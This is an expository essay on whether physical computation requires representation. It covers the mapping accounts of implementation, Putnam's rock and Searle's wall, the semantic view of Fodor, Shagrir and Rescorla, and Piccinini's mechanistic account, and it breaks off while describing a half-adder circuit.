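# Computation without representation: the mechanistic account of computing and neural network circuits

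## What it means for a physical system to compute

Pocket calculators compute, and according to many theories of the mind, so do brains. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes such systems from, say, a rock. On the semantic view, computing is a way of processing representations, which are states that are about something. Jerry Fodor summarized this view as "no computation without representation". On the mechanistic account, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has done much to develop, a computing system is a mechanism, a system of organized parts, whose function is to manipulate certain physical states according to a rule. In many computers those states represent something, but on this account the system would compute even if they didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes both positions and several rivals.

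### Abstract and concrete computation

Mathematicians can study computation without considering any physical device. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians wanted an exact definition of an algorithm. Turing's answer was the Turing machine, a head that moves along a tape of squares, reads one symbol at a time and follows a finite table of instructions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes each instruction as specifying the current state, the symbol read, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, a short table can negate a sentence letter, roughly by writing a tilde in front of it or erasing one that is already there. Such a machine computes a mathematical function, in this case a mapping from input strings of symbols to output strings. This is abstract computation, because the definition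 leaves out materials, energy and wear, and theorems about Turing machines hold whether or not anyone builds one.

Concrete computation takes place in physical devices. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that someone who opens a home computer is unlikely to find a tape or any 0s and 1s in it. The computer contains voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s. So some relation must hold between a device and an abstract machine for the device to count as running it. Philosophers call this relation implementation, and the problem of implementation is to say what it consists in.

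Implementing a computation differs from being simulated by one. A meteorologist can write a program that models a hurricane, and the computer that runs the program computes, but it does not follow that the hurricane does. The same holds for rivers, planetary systems and rocks. A theory of implementation has to explain why being describable by a program differs from running one, or why the difference is an illusion.

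### The simple mapping account and a rock in the sun

One of the earliest theories came from Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, and it is now usual to call it the simple mapping account. According to it, a physical system implements a computation when two conditions hold:

- there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation;
- whenever the computation calls for a move from one state to another, and the system is in a physical state that maps onto the earlier one, the system then goes into a physical state that maps onto the later one.

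Physical quantities usually vary continuously, while a Turing machine has countably many states at most, so in practice anyone mapping one to the other first groups the physical states and then maps each group onto one computational state. The mapping account is appealing because it relies only on the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving map and fits almost any kind of computational model.

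An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows its weakness. A NOT gate turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so if its output becomes its next input, it alternates forever between 0 and 1. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 onto 0, and T+1 and T+3 onto 1, the rock also goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Moment | Rock's temperature | State the mapping assigns | State the gate must enter next |
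|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | T+1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | T+2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | T+3 | 1 | (the run ends) |

Each entry in the last column matches the assigned state in the row below it. Both conditions hold, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements a NOT gate with feedback. The grouping looks contrived because T+2 is further from T than T+1 is, but the definition allows it.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

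Putnam turned this kind of example into a general proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers reconstructs the proof step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for passing from one to the next. Putnam begins with automata that take no input, and he assumes that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, since light and gravity from changing surroundings keep altering it. Suppose an automaton must pass through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and let s1 be a rock's condition during the first minute after 12:00, s2 its condition during the next minute, and so on up to s7. We can define a physical state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "s2 or s4 or s6". Between 12:00 and 12:07, the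 rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, as the automaton requires. The same construction works for any object and any automaton without inputs, and Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every such automaton.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock does not respond to inputs as these automata do. He claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. If so, what happens inside a system makes no difference to which of these computations it performs. Chalmers gives the example of one machine that outputs zero whatever it receives, and another that checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs zero in either case. By Putnam's reasoning, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second.

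Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. On the textbook definition, he argued, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. His argument is weaker than Putnam's proof about the rock, but he drew a deeper conclusion from it, that whether something computes depends on an observer. A carburetor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it must produce a certain physical effect. A computer, he thought, needs only something to which an observer can assign 0s and 1s.

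If these arguments work, we would learn nothing about the brain from being told that it runs a program, since the rock runs one too. Anyone who also believes that running the right program is enough to have a mind would have to accept that rocks have minds. Computer science's distinctions between more and less powerful machines would also mean nothing when applied to physical machines.

### Counterfactual and causal restrictions

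Most replies keep the mapping and add conditions to it. A counterfactual restriction requires the transitions to hold in unrealized cases too, so that if the system *were* in a state that maps onto 0, it *would* go into a state that maps onto 1. The rock fails this test. Its temperatures followed the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 on one particular morning, but had it been at T in the evening, it would have cooled. A causal restriction requires the earlier state to bring about the later one. The rock fails this test too, since it reaches T+1 because the sun warms it, not because it was at T.

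Chalmers applies both ideas to Putnam's proof and finds two gaps. First, Putnam argued that state *a* determines state *b*, but his argument assumes information about the rock's surroundings during the later minute. In slightly different weather, the rock might have gone from *a* to a state other than *b*. Second, an automaton may have a rule that takes C to D, but if it never enters C on a given run, Putnam's mapping gives C no physical counterpart. The mapping therefore captures only a trace, the sequence of states on one run, and misses the rest of the machine.

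Chalmers shows that counterfactuals alone are not enough to rule out trivial implementations. Suppose an object contains a clock, which runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it is given. In a rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks as the dial. One dial setting can then stand for the run that begins at the automaton's starting state, and other settings for runs that begin at states the first run leaves out. Every transition now holds reliably, including those that never occur, so the rock implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. A device that always outputs zero still counts as implementing the prime-number checker if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

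Chalmers's remedy is to use a different kind of abstract machine, the combinatorial-state automaton. Each of its states combines the states of separate components, like the squares of a tape or the cells of a grid, and each component has its own rule for what it does next. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must influence one another as the rules require, in every combination of their states. An automaton with 1,000 components of ten values each has 10^1000 possible states, and each state imposes its own constraint on the next. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, Chalmers estimates that the chance of an arbitrary object meeting all these constraints is below one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

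Chalmers admits that his definition does not yet exclude a system in which each part stores the complete previous state of all the others, though he thinks such a system should not count. With three components, it would triple in size at every step and soon outgrow the known universe. The definition may also be too strict in requiring separate regions, since a computer with virtual memory moves its data from place to place.

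Others doubt that the restrictions settle the matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers had already conceded much the same about Putnam's rock. They disagree about whether a trace is enough. For ordinary computing it plainly is not, since a calculator that shows 12 for 7 + 5 but would also have shown 12 for 8 + 5 does not add. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories with such restrictions remain consistent with a weaker version of the universal result. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that implementation need not be trivial even if every system implements every computation, provided that ascriptions of computation depend on context. Still, the restrictions exclude the warming rock,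 and if programs are modeled as combinatorial automata, the wall does not, for all practical purposes, implement WordStar.

Searle anticipated this. He allowed that a tighter definition might keep the wall from running WordStar, but said it would not answer his main objection, that 0s and 1s exist only relative to someone who assigns them. Chalmers answers that an observer may choose which computational description of a system to use, but whether that description is true of the system does not depend on the observer. This seems right, but it leaves open whether any one of the true descriptions should count, ahead of the others, as *the* computation that the system performs.

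### Three questions that the debate runs together

The arguments about rocks and walls mix up at least three things a theory might explain: whether a system computes at all, which computation it performs, and what explains its behavior. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) separates the first two. A laptop differs from a table in whether it computes, while a laptop that multiplies lists of numbers differs from one that analyzes sound waves in which computation it performs. A conference paper, *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories*, argues that worries about triviality have helped blur this distinction, and that there are two kinds of triviality, one for each question.

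Chalmers holds that everything implements some computation, if only a trivial one with a single state, but that very few systems implement any given complex one. His desktop computer was running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and he saw no need to pick one of them as the real computation. Some philosophers find it hard to accept that everything computes, because computer science seems to treat computing systems as special. The mechanistic account is partly an attempt to be stricter about what counts as computing, as is the robust mapping account that Piccinini later defended with Neal Anderson.

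Even if a system performs a certain computation, that computation may or may not explain the behavior in question. Chalmers notes that digestion, like every other process, implements some computation. But a silicon chip could implement the same computation without breaking down any food, so the computation does not explain why the stomach digests. He believes thinking is different, because a system thinks in virtue of the computation it implements.

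### Vehicle, content and individuation in a tally counter

Most of the dispute between the semantic view and the mechanistic account is about which computation a system performs. The hand counter that a doorman clicks for each guest illustrates the terms needed to follow it. The counter has three wheels side by side, each with ten positions. Every click moves the right-hand wheel on by one, and when a wheel goes past its last position, it moves the wheel to its left on by one. The positions of the wheels are the vehicle, the physical state that the device manipulates, considered apart from any meaning. Their content is what they represent, such as 212 guests when the doorman reads them that way. In electronic circuits, the vehicles are voltages. Searle cites Ned Block's example of gates in which 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, an assignment Block calls conventional.

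The question of individuation is what makes a state or process one computational state or process rather than another. Suppose one person counts guests with a mechanical counter and a birdwatcher counts geese with the same model. If contents such as guests and geese individuate computations, the two counters perform different computations. If only the numbers matter, or only the wheels, they perform the same one. Individuating by numbers can also give a different result from individuating by wheels. If the digits are printed in reverse order, with 9 in place of 0, a counter at its starting position shows 999, and each click subtracts one until it reaches 000. The wheels turn exactly as before, so the computation is unchanged if only the vehicles, here the wheels, matter. If the numbers matter, a device for adding one has become a device for subtracting one.

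Chalmers individuates computations without appealing to content. He argues that content is too poorly understood to be part of the foundation, and that a Turing machine with a randomly chosen table of instructions is still a Turing machine, even if it has no sensible interpretation. A defender of the semantic view can accept that such a machine exists on paper and still hold that a physical device does not compute unless its states are about something.

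### Why the dispute bears on neural networks

Circuit-level interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the part of it that produces a given behavior. The network consists of many simple numerical units connected by weights. Training sets the weights, and no programmer writes the steps that the finished network follows. Researchers alter selected internal activity, see whether the behavior changes, and call the part responsible a circuit. They also look for features, which are patterns of activity that they treat as single variables, and usually label each with what it stands for. Activity and weights correspond to the wheels of the tally counter, and labels correspond to the guests or geese being counted. In the simplest early networks, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a unit represents a concept only because the modeler decides that it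 does. In a trained network, researchers must work out the label and can get it wrong. If the semantic view is correct, a wrong label may mean that they have misidentified the computation, but if Piccinini is correct, they may have described the computation accurately and been wrong only about what it represents. The concern that mappings are too easy to construct also applies here, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match one network to many different algorithms.

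## The semantic view and the arguments for it

Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", from *The Language of Thought* (1975), leaves open what sort of representation computing requires and what exactly depends on it. The philosopher Mark Sprevak gives a more careful version, which he calls the received view. Dewhurst, a critic of the view, quotes it as holding that a physical process counts as a computation only if it has representational content. For Sprevak, having content requires only that an entity be about something or refer to something, and the entity need not belong to a thinking agent.

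Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends a version of the semantic view that allows for many kinds of content. The states of a laptop mean what its designers and users take them to mean, while the content of brain states presumably does not come from an outside interpreter. Content need not be structured like a sentence, and internal states need not have content at all. A simple neural network that maps input units directly onto output units has no internal representations, though its inputs and outputs may represent something. Shagrir does require that a representation can be wrong. If a horse in poor light triggers a state that stands for cows, the state still stands for cows and so misrepresents the horse.

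Everyone in the dispute agrees that computers often process meaningful symbols. Defenders of the semantic view claim that content helps individuate every physically possible computation, though other properties may help too. Their opponents claim that content never does. One computation without any content would therefore refute the semantic view, and one individuated even partly by content would refute the opposing view. An intermediate position is that content helps individuate some computations but not others.

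The semantic view also does not imply that computers respond to meaning. A pocket calculator responds to the physical form of its 0s and 1s, and would go through the same process if we interpreted them differently or not at all. Fodor accepted this, and called computational processes formal for that reason. But the properties by which we classify a process need not be the ones it responds to. It therefore does not follow, as some critics infer, that content cannot help determine what a system computes because it has no causal effect. A coin-operated machine responds to a coin's size and weight, but whether the coin is genuine depends on where it came from. Shagrir draws the same distinction, as do Piccinini and the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who both reject the semantic view.

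### Which systems compute and which computation they perform

In the weaker form of the semantic view, content distinguishes computing systems from everything else. In the stronger form, content also determines which computation a system performs, so two systems may differ computationally because their states mean different things.

Fodor held only the weaker form. Shagrir (2018, *In defense of the semantic view of computation*) points out that Fodor used representation to distinguish computers from other things, but sorted computations into kinds by their syntax, the formal properties of symbols and the ways they combine. Shagrir leaves open whether this combination is consistent. It looks consistent at first, since a dictionary includes only strings of letters that mean something, yet orders them by spelling. The reverse combination, in which content helps to sort computations into kinds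 but isn't required for computing, makes little sense, because if content always helps to determine which computation a system performs, a system without content performs no particular computation.

| | Does content mark off computers? | Does content settle which computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | No |
| Shagrir | Yes | Yes |
| Burge, Rescorla | No | Sometimes |
| Chalmers, Piccinini | No | No |

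The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that the content of visual states helps to individuate them as computational states, but he also describes a case of "computation without representation". Shagrir therefore groups him with Rescorla.

### Wide and narrow content

Those who think that content determines which computation a system performs disagree about what kind of content matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with two physically identical cognitive systems, A and B. System A produces a symbol S when it is in front of a body of water, thinks of water or plans to do something with water. System B uses a physically identical symbol in the same way, but it lives where the lakes contain twater, a different substance that looks just like water.

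Externalists such as Burge say the two systems are in different computational states, because S stands for water in one and for twater in the other. This content is wide because it depends partly on the system's surroundings. Internalists such as Gabriel Segal say the two systems are in the same state. They individuate computational states by narrow content, which depends only on the system's intrinsic properties and is therefore the same in physical duplicates. Frances Egan replaces both kinds of content with mathematical content, such as numbers, which duplicates also share.

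The problem with wide content is that if every difference in surroundings changed the computation, psychologists would lose generalizations that hold for both A and B. Shagrir replies that most changes in content leave the computation as it was. If we decided that a calculator's 0 meant apple and its 1 meant orange, the calculator would still perform the same computation. On his view, content matters when it changes which physical states we group together as one computational state. Narrow content avoids the problem, but it is harder to say what the symbol means in both systems if it means neither water nor twater.

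### The argument from mathematical functions

The simplest argument for the semantic view starts from arithmetic:

1. Addition is a mathematical function that takes numbers to a number.
2. The states of a physical device, such as voltages or wheel positions, are not numbers.
3. So a device adds only if its states represent numbers.
4. What holds for addition holds for any other mathematical function that a device computes, so every computing device represents.

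In his review of Piccinini's *Physical Computation*, Rescorla accepts the argument as it applies to addition. He writes that a computer cannot add or divide numbers without representing them, and that people originally built computers to do arithmetic.

The usual reply is that mathematical functions need not be about numbers. One such function takes the strings "7" and "5" to the string "12", and a device can compute it by handling marks, whether or not the marks mean anything. Shagrir cites a textbook by Lewis and Papadimitriou that first explains how a Turing machine computes mathematical functions from strings to strings, and only afterwards interprets the strings as numbers. He suggests that talk of computing on uninterpreted strings derives from talk of computing on numbers. But the textbook explains them in the opposite order, and its definition for strings is complete before it introduces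 numbers.

The argument from addition does not extend to all computation. A program that reverses a list of letters computes a mathematical function without needing to represent anything, since its inputs and outputs are the letters themselves. At most, the argument shows that devices that do arithmetic must represent numbers. Someone could reject even that by saying that such devices compute on numerals and that people use them to add numbers.

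### The argument from cognitive science

A second argument appeals to what scientists do when they describe a computing system:

1. The best guide to what a system computes is the science that successfully explains it.
2. Psychologists who study perception describe computations by their content.
3. So at least some computations in the mind are what they are partly because of their content.

Burge and Rescorla give vision as their main example. On their account, psychologists explain how the visual system gets from retinal stimulation to estimates of the shape, size and color of distant objects, and they classify the resulting states by the shapes, sizes and colors they represent. Christopher Peacocke adds that what psychologists explain is often relational. For example, a description that leaves out a place cannot explain why someone reached toward it.

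Scientific practice does not uniformly support the semantic view. Piccinini appeals to computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can do, whose practitioners identify machines by their instructions and strings without interpreting either. Whether a Turing machine ever halts, for instance, does not depend on what its symbols mean. Shagrir answers that a theory may leave out a property that its objects must have. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information without regard to meaning, but it does not follow that meaning has nothing to do with what makes a state informational. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because in the case of Chalmers's randomly chosen Turing machine the mathematicians do not seem to have left anything out.

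One can also accept the psychologists' descriptions and still reject the conclusion. Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, discusses an experiment in which neuroscientists found that the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, produces brief sequences of activity that encode paths through space. This describes the activity in terms of its content. Miłkowski, who defends a mechanistic account of his own, thinks such descriptions help researchers say what the mechanism is for, and so rule out some models of how it works. On this view, content helps identify the capacity that needs explaining, and the computation is part of the explanation.

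Rescorla doubts that much of psychology fits this division of labor. He argues that scientists studying perception and motor control make no significant use of computational descriptions that leave out both content and the brain's particular material. He also notes that Piccinini takes his examples almost entirely from artificial computers. This is a fair complaint about the evidence so far, and it makes the argument from cognitive science the best reason to think that content individuates some computations. But that argument doesn't apply to laptops, so it gives no reason to think that content individuates all computations.

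### The argument from syntax

Many philosophers who leave content out of computation put syntax in its place. A computer, they say, manipulates symbols according to their form. Tim Crane objected in a 1990 paper subtitled "No syntax without semantics". His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. To classify a computation by syntax, we must be able to say when two physical states are instances of the same symbol.
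2. Physical similarity alone does not tell us, because instances of one symbol always differ physically in some way.
3. Only what the states mean can tell us.
4. So any classification by syntax already relies on meaning.

Fodor held that syntax determines which computation a system performs. If Crane is right, content determines the syntax, so Fodor would be committed to the stronger position he wanted to avoid.

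The weak point is the claim that only meaning can group different physical states into one computational type. Suppose that 3.9 volts and 4.1 volts both count as a 1 in some circuit. This could be because both stand for the same thing, or because the circuit's gates respond to both in the same way. Stephen Stich developed an account of syntax along these lines in 1983. He held that a system contains syntactic objects if its behaviorally relevant states map onto the types that some grammar defines, and if a theory explains the system's behavior by formal relations among those types. The account does not require the types to mean anything.

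Stich meant the structure of sentences, which is more than computing requires. In computability theory, a machine can operate on any string of letters from a finite alphabet, whether or not the letters combine grammatically, and two marks are the same letter if the machine treats them alike. Crane's objection still applies only if a device's behavior allows more than one way of grouping marks into letters. Shagrir bases his main argument for the semantic view on such devices.

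### The argument from rocks and stomachs

Much of the appeal of the semantic view comes from the problem of rocks and walls that run programs. Shagrir offers what he calls the standard argument:

1. The clearest examples of computing systems, such as laptops, chess machines and brains, carry content.
2. Many systems that do not compute, such as stomachs, hurricanes and rocks, carry none.
3. Accounts that do without content have serious difficulty in drawing the line between the two groups.
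4. So the semantic view has an advantage over them.

Unlike the others, this argument only compares theories. One objection to the semantic view is that representation is too common to distinguish computing from other activities. Painting a picture and recording a speech both involve manipulating representations, but few people would call either one computing. Shagrir replies that he takes content to be necessary but not sufficient for computing, and he adds the condition that the system must model what it represents.

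A related worry is that content is too easy to assign. We could, for example, give numbers to the states of a stomach. Shagrir accepts that if someone did so, and the stomach met the other conditions, it would compute, but he sees no harm in this because nobody has. On this view, whether a stomach or a laptop computes depends partly on people. Piccinini objects that whether his laptop is computing does not seem to depend on how an observer interprets it. Shagrir answers that the laptop implements a formal structure whatever anyone thinks, and that brains may have content independently of observers, but he still makes the laptop's status as a computer depend partly on people.

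The harder objection is that the semantic view excludes too much. In the Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), Piccinini claims that we can define almost any standard example of a computing system without mentioning representations. Rescorla's example is a vending machine that accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins, moves between three internal states and gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents change. We could say that one of the states represents how much the customer still owes, but the machine follows its rules whether or not we say so.

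Shagrir accepts that the vending machine implements an abstract automaton but denies that it computes anything. If it did, he says, then so would every stomach and hurricane, since they all implement some automaton, and the word "computing" would add nothing to "physical process". His view is plausible for an old vending machine, but it is hard to believe that a laptop running a randomly generated program on random strings isn't computing. The laptop may run correctly or crash, and a programmer could work out why even though the strings mean nothing.

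Shagrir's reason for excluding the vending machine also assumes that only content can distinguish it from a hurricane. But there may be other ways to distinguish them. Miłkowski argues that a rock is not a computer because its parts were not designed or selected to perform a computation. If a device's function can distinguish computers from other systems, the third premise of the standard argument is false, and the argument is much weaker.

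### The threat of circularity

Many philosophers hope to explain in natural terms how a brain state comes to be about something, and some appeal to computation to do so. Piccinini points out that they cannot also hold the semantic view without arguing in a circle, because that view explains computation partly by the content of the states involved.

Fodor himself came close to this circle. On Shagrir's reading, he explained what a state represents by its causal connections with things in the world, but explained what makes it a representation in functional and computational terms. If nothing is a representation without the right computational role, and nothing computes without representations, neither notion can explain the other. Sprevak describes a similar problem for cognitive science. Describing the brain's computations does not help scientists explain the mind in non-mental terms if computation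 itself involves mental properties.

There are several ways out:

- Shagrir accepts that an appeal to computation is not enough by itself to explain content in natural terms. A defender of the semantic view who wants such an explanation must give it separately, for instance by appealing to causes or to evolutionary history.
- Rescorla sees no need for an explanation of that kind. Biologists have no reductive definition of a virus, he notes, nor economists of an interest rate, and both sciences do well without one.
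- Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, drops the semantic view and goes the other way, accounting for computation by function and then using computation to shed light on representation.

The semantic view could still be true despite this objection, but anyone who adopts it must give up one popular way of explaining content. This is a serious problem only for those who need that explanation.

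Piccinini also argues that any classification of computations by content presupposes a classification that does not use content. He says that theories of mental content do not apply to ordinary computers, so whatever minds and computers have in common as computing systems must be something other than content. Shagrir replies that both have content, though of different kinds. Rescorla replies that even if the content of mental states depends on something without content, that something could be the biology of neurons, with no need for a content-free computational description in between.

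### Rescorla's intermediate position

In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2014) rejects the semantic view as a general thesis, but he thinks that many computations involve content essentially. He derives both claims from his account of implementation, on which a physical system implements an abstract model if and only if the model describes it accurately. An abstract model, such as a finite-state machine or a program, encodes instructions for passing from state to state, so whether content matters depends on whether the instructions mention it.

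One of his examples is a model of an elevator in a two-story building. The model has four buttons and four states, which specify whether the door is open or closed and whether the elevator is on the first floor or the second. Under one instruction, if someone presses "U" while the elevator is on the first floor with its door closed, the elevator goes up with its door closed. A system that implements the model must have a door and must travel between floors, but its states need not represent anything, so the example is a counterexample to the semantic view. It also counts against Chalmers's view that implementation depends only on causal structure, because a box with the same buttons and pattern of transitions, but no door or floors, does not implement the model.

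Rescorla's example of the opposite case is a machine from a computer science textbook that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method. It has three registers, or storage places, called a, b and t. At each step it divides the number in a by the number in b, puts the remainder in t, and then copies b into a and t into b. When b holds zero, the answer is in a. The instructions are stated in terms of remainders, and only numbers have remainders. Rescorla therefore argues that a system must represent numbers to follow such instructions.

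He supports this with the example of two physically identical machines. One belongs to a society that writes numbers in base 10, and the other to a society that writes them in base 13, where "115" stands for the number we call 187 and "20" for 26. Both machines start with "115" in a and "20" in b, and they go through the same physical steps.

| Numerals in a and b | Numeral written in t | Read in base 10 | Read in base 13 |
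|---|---|---|---|
| "115", "20" | "15" | remainder is 15: correct | remainder is 5, but "15" stands for 18 |
| "20", "15" | "5" | remainder is 5: correct | remainder is 8, but "5" stands for 5 |
| "15", "5" | "0" | remainder is 0: correct | remainder is 3, but "0" stands for 0 |

Both machines finish with "5" in a. This is the right answer in the first society, but in the second it is not even a common divisor, since 5 does not divide 26. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine implements the textbook model. Since the machines are identical inside, the difference must lie in the people who use them. In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2013) concludes more generally that a system's social environment can help determine what it computes.

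Miłkowski objected to an earlier version of the example, in which both societies run the same program in the programming language Scheme. Scheme's official definition specifies decimal digits, and a base-13 society would need three more. He argues that its members have misunderstood the language, just as someone who took PowerPoint for a word processor would be wrong about PowerPoint. Rescorla suggested base 8 instead, which needs no extra digits, so that "100" would mean 64 to one society and 100 to the other. But given "36" and "27", the machine would answer "9", which is not a digit in base 8. Still, Miłkowski concedes that what a mechanism is for may depend on how people use it, and that their use may involve meaning.

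A critic could also rewrite the instructions to be about numerals, and both machines would then follow them equally well. Rescorla replies that this changes the model. A binary machine and a decimal machine can both follow the instruction to add 1, but only the decimal machine can follow an instruction to replace one decimal numeral with the next. Computer scientists use the more general instruction, and he sees no good reason for them to give it up.

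Shagrir disagrees with Rescorla about what implementation is. He thinks that implementing a model never involves content and that computing always does, so for him the elevator implements its model without computing. Rescorla's disagreement with Piccinini and Chalmers is narrower than it first appears, because he grants, for the sake of argument, that any system which implements a model also implements one that mentions only causal structure. The two divisor machines would then share one computation and differ in another, and the remaining question is whether the shared one has priority. Rescorla finds it plausible that descriptions without content have priority for many artificial computers, perhaps all, but he sees no evidence that they do for the mind.

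## The mechanistic account, part by part

If computing doesn't consist in processing content, something else must distinguish calculators from rocks. Piccinini thinks it is the functions of their parts. A pump moves water because each part has a function and the parts are arranged so that they can perform their functions. We can explain this without asking whether anything in the pump represents anything. He thinks we can explain a calculator in the same way, except that its function is to compute.

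In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) sets out what a theory of computing should achieve. It should make what a system computes a matter of fact, and explain how computations inside a system produce its outward behavior. It should count calculators and Turing machines as computing, and exclude planetary systems, hurricanes and digestion. It should also explain computing mistakes, and why a laptop has more computing power than a single logic gate. The simple mapping account, on which a warming rock implements a NOT gate with feedback, fails several of these criteria.

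### Mechanisms and teleological functions

Biologists and engineers explain many systems in terms of their parts. To explain how blood circulates, a biologist identifies the heart, valves and vessels, says what each does, and shows how their arrangement keeps the blood moving. A mechanism, in Piccinini's sense, is a system whose capacities we can explain by its parts, their functions and their organization.

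Computers fit this pattern. A computer has processors, memory units, and input and output devices. A processor consists of registers and circuits, and the circuits consist of logic gates, which take in one or two signals and put out one or two. Computational explanation stops at the gates. We can explain how a gate works in terms of its transistors, but the transistors do not perform smaller computations that add up to the gate's. For this reason, Piccinini calls gates primitive computing components.

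A part's function is only some of what the part does. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function in the circulation of blood. This function is teleological because the heart is for pumping and can fail at it. In 2007 Piccinini left open what gives a part its function. He later argued, in his book *Physical Computation* (2015) and in a summary on the Brains Blog, that teleological functions are causal contributions to the goals of organisms. A heart contributes to an animal's survival, and a refrigerator to people's goal of keeping food fresh.

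On this theory, artifacts compute only because there are organisms with goals. But an artifact can compute without anyone interpreting its states, and Piccinini thinks no theory should require such interpretation. If computing always needed an outside mind to interpret it, a mind could compute only if another mind interpreted it, and so on without end. People's goals often involve meaning, as when someone buys a calculator to add up prices. Whether this brings content into the account depends on whether we can specify what the calculator's parts do without mentioning prices or numbers.

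### Vehicles, rules and medium independence

On the blog, Piccinini defined a vehicle as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change there and leave again. The voltage on a wire is an example. A computing system manipulates its vehicles according to a rule, which specifies the output for each input and, where relevant, each internal state. The rule must cover every input of the relevant kind, and the output must depend on what the input is made up of. "Put the words in alphabetical order" is such a rule, since it applies to any list of words and its result depends on the words in the list.

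On the mechanistic account, a system can compute without representing the rule it follows. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that a system computes only if internal representations of rules cause its steps. Piccinini objects that an ordinary Turing machine follows its table without representing it, so their view would exclude many standard examples of computing.

The last ingredient is medium independence. A vehicle is medium-independent if its processing depends only on how its portions differ along some relevant dimension, and not on other physical properties such as what it is made of. A computation on voltages can therefore also run on gears or magnetic states, provided they can take enough different states and can be organized in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such vehicles are also called "medium-flexible". Maley, in *Medium Independence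 and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that the notion can mean two different things.

Medium independence requires more than things of one kind having different makeups. Piccinini (2016), in *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, explains the difference with mousetraps and corkscrews. A mousetrap can use a spring, a cage or glue, but it has to catch mice. It is defined by a specific physical effect, so it is not medium-independent. Sorting a list is medium-independent because it is defined only in terms of the items and their order.

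Together, these parts define a computing system as a mechanism with the teleological function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule that applies to those vehicles. In *Computation vs. Information Processing*, Piccinini and Scarantino call this computation in the generic sense. The definition doesn't require the vehicles to have content, but it allows them to. Piccinini and Scarantino accept that the states of ordinary computers are almost always representations.

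### Digits, strings and processors

Piccinini first worked out the account for digital computation, which requires physical counterparts of the letters, strings and instructions in the mathematical definition.

The counterpart of a letter is a digit, a physical state or item that belongs to one of finitely many types. A digit in this sense need not stand for a number. The types depend on how the device responds. Two voltages belong to the same type if they affect the device's parts so similarly that the difference never changes an output, and to different types if their effects differ enough to produce different outputs wherever the rule requires it. A voltage too far from the standard values is not a digit.

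The warming rock counted as a NOT gate only because we could group its temperatures as we liked. We could also group a computer's voltages in many ways, but one grouping matches how its parts behave. Its memory cells settle only at certain voltages, and its gates respond to nearby voltages in the same way. Engineers work hard to find parts that behave like this, and relabeling the voltages can't change which ones produce the same response.

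A string is an ordered sequence of digits. On the tape of a physical Turing machine, the digits are ordered in space, from left to right. In a finite-state automaton, which has no tape, they are ordered by when they arrive. A modern computer may store a long string in pieces across its memory and keep an ordered list of their addresses, which fixes the order of the string. A processor is a part whose function is to take in strings of digits and put out others according to a fixed rule. Computers also have parts that do not handle digits, such as batteries, fans and cases.

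A memory cell that switches from one standard voltage to another passes through the voltages in between, which belong to no type. The device still works because its parts act only at set moments, after the voltages have settled. Piccinini concludes that without such synchronization there would be no well-defined digits and so no complex computation.

### A half-adder without numbers

The half-adder is the smallest circuit that does anything like arithmetic. It consists of an AND gate and an XOR gate that share the same two inputs. Shagrir described such a pair of gates in 2001, and Dewhurst sets out their behavior in a table of voltages in *Individuation Without Representation* (2016).

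The names AND and XOR come from logic and suggest truth and falsity, so we will call the gates B and D to keep the description neutral.

The circuit has two input wires, each of which branches so that both gates receive both signals. Each gate has one output wire. The vehicles are voltages between 0 and 10 volts. Voltages below 5 volts form the class "low", and those above 5 volts form the class "high". (A real circuit would leave a gap between the classes, so that no working voltage falls near the border.) Gate B's function is to output a high voltage when *both* inputs are high, and a low one otherwise. Gate D's function is to output a high voltage when the inputs *differ*, and a low one otherwise.

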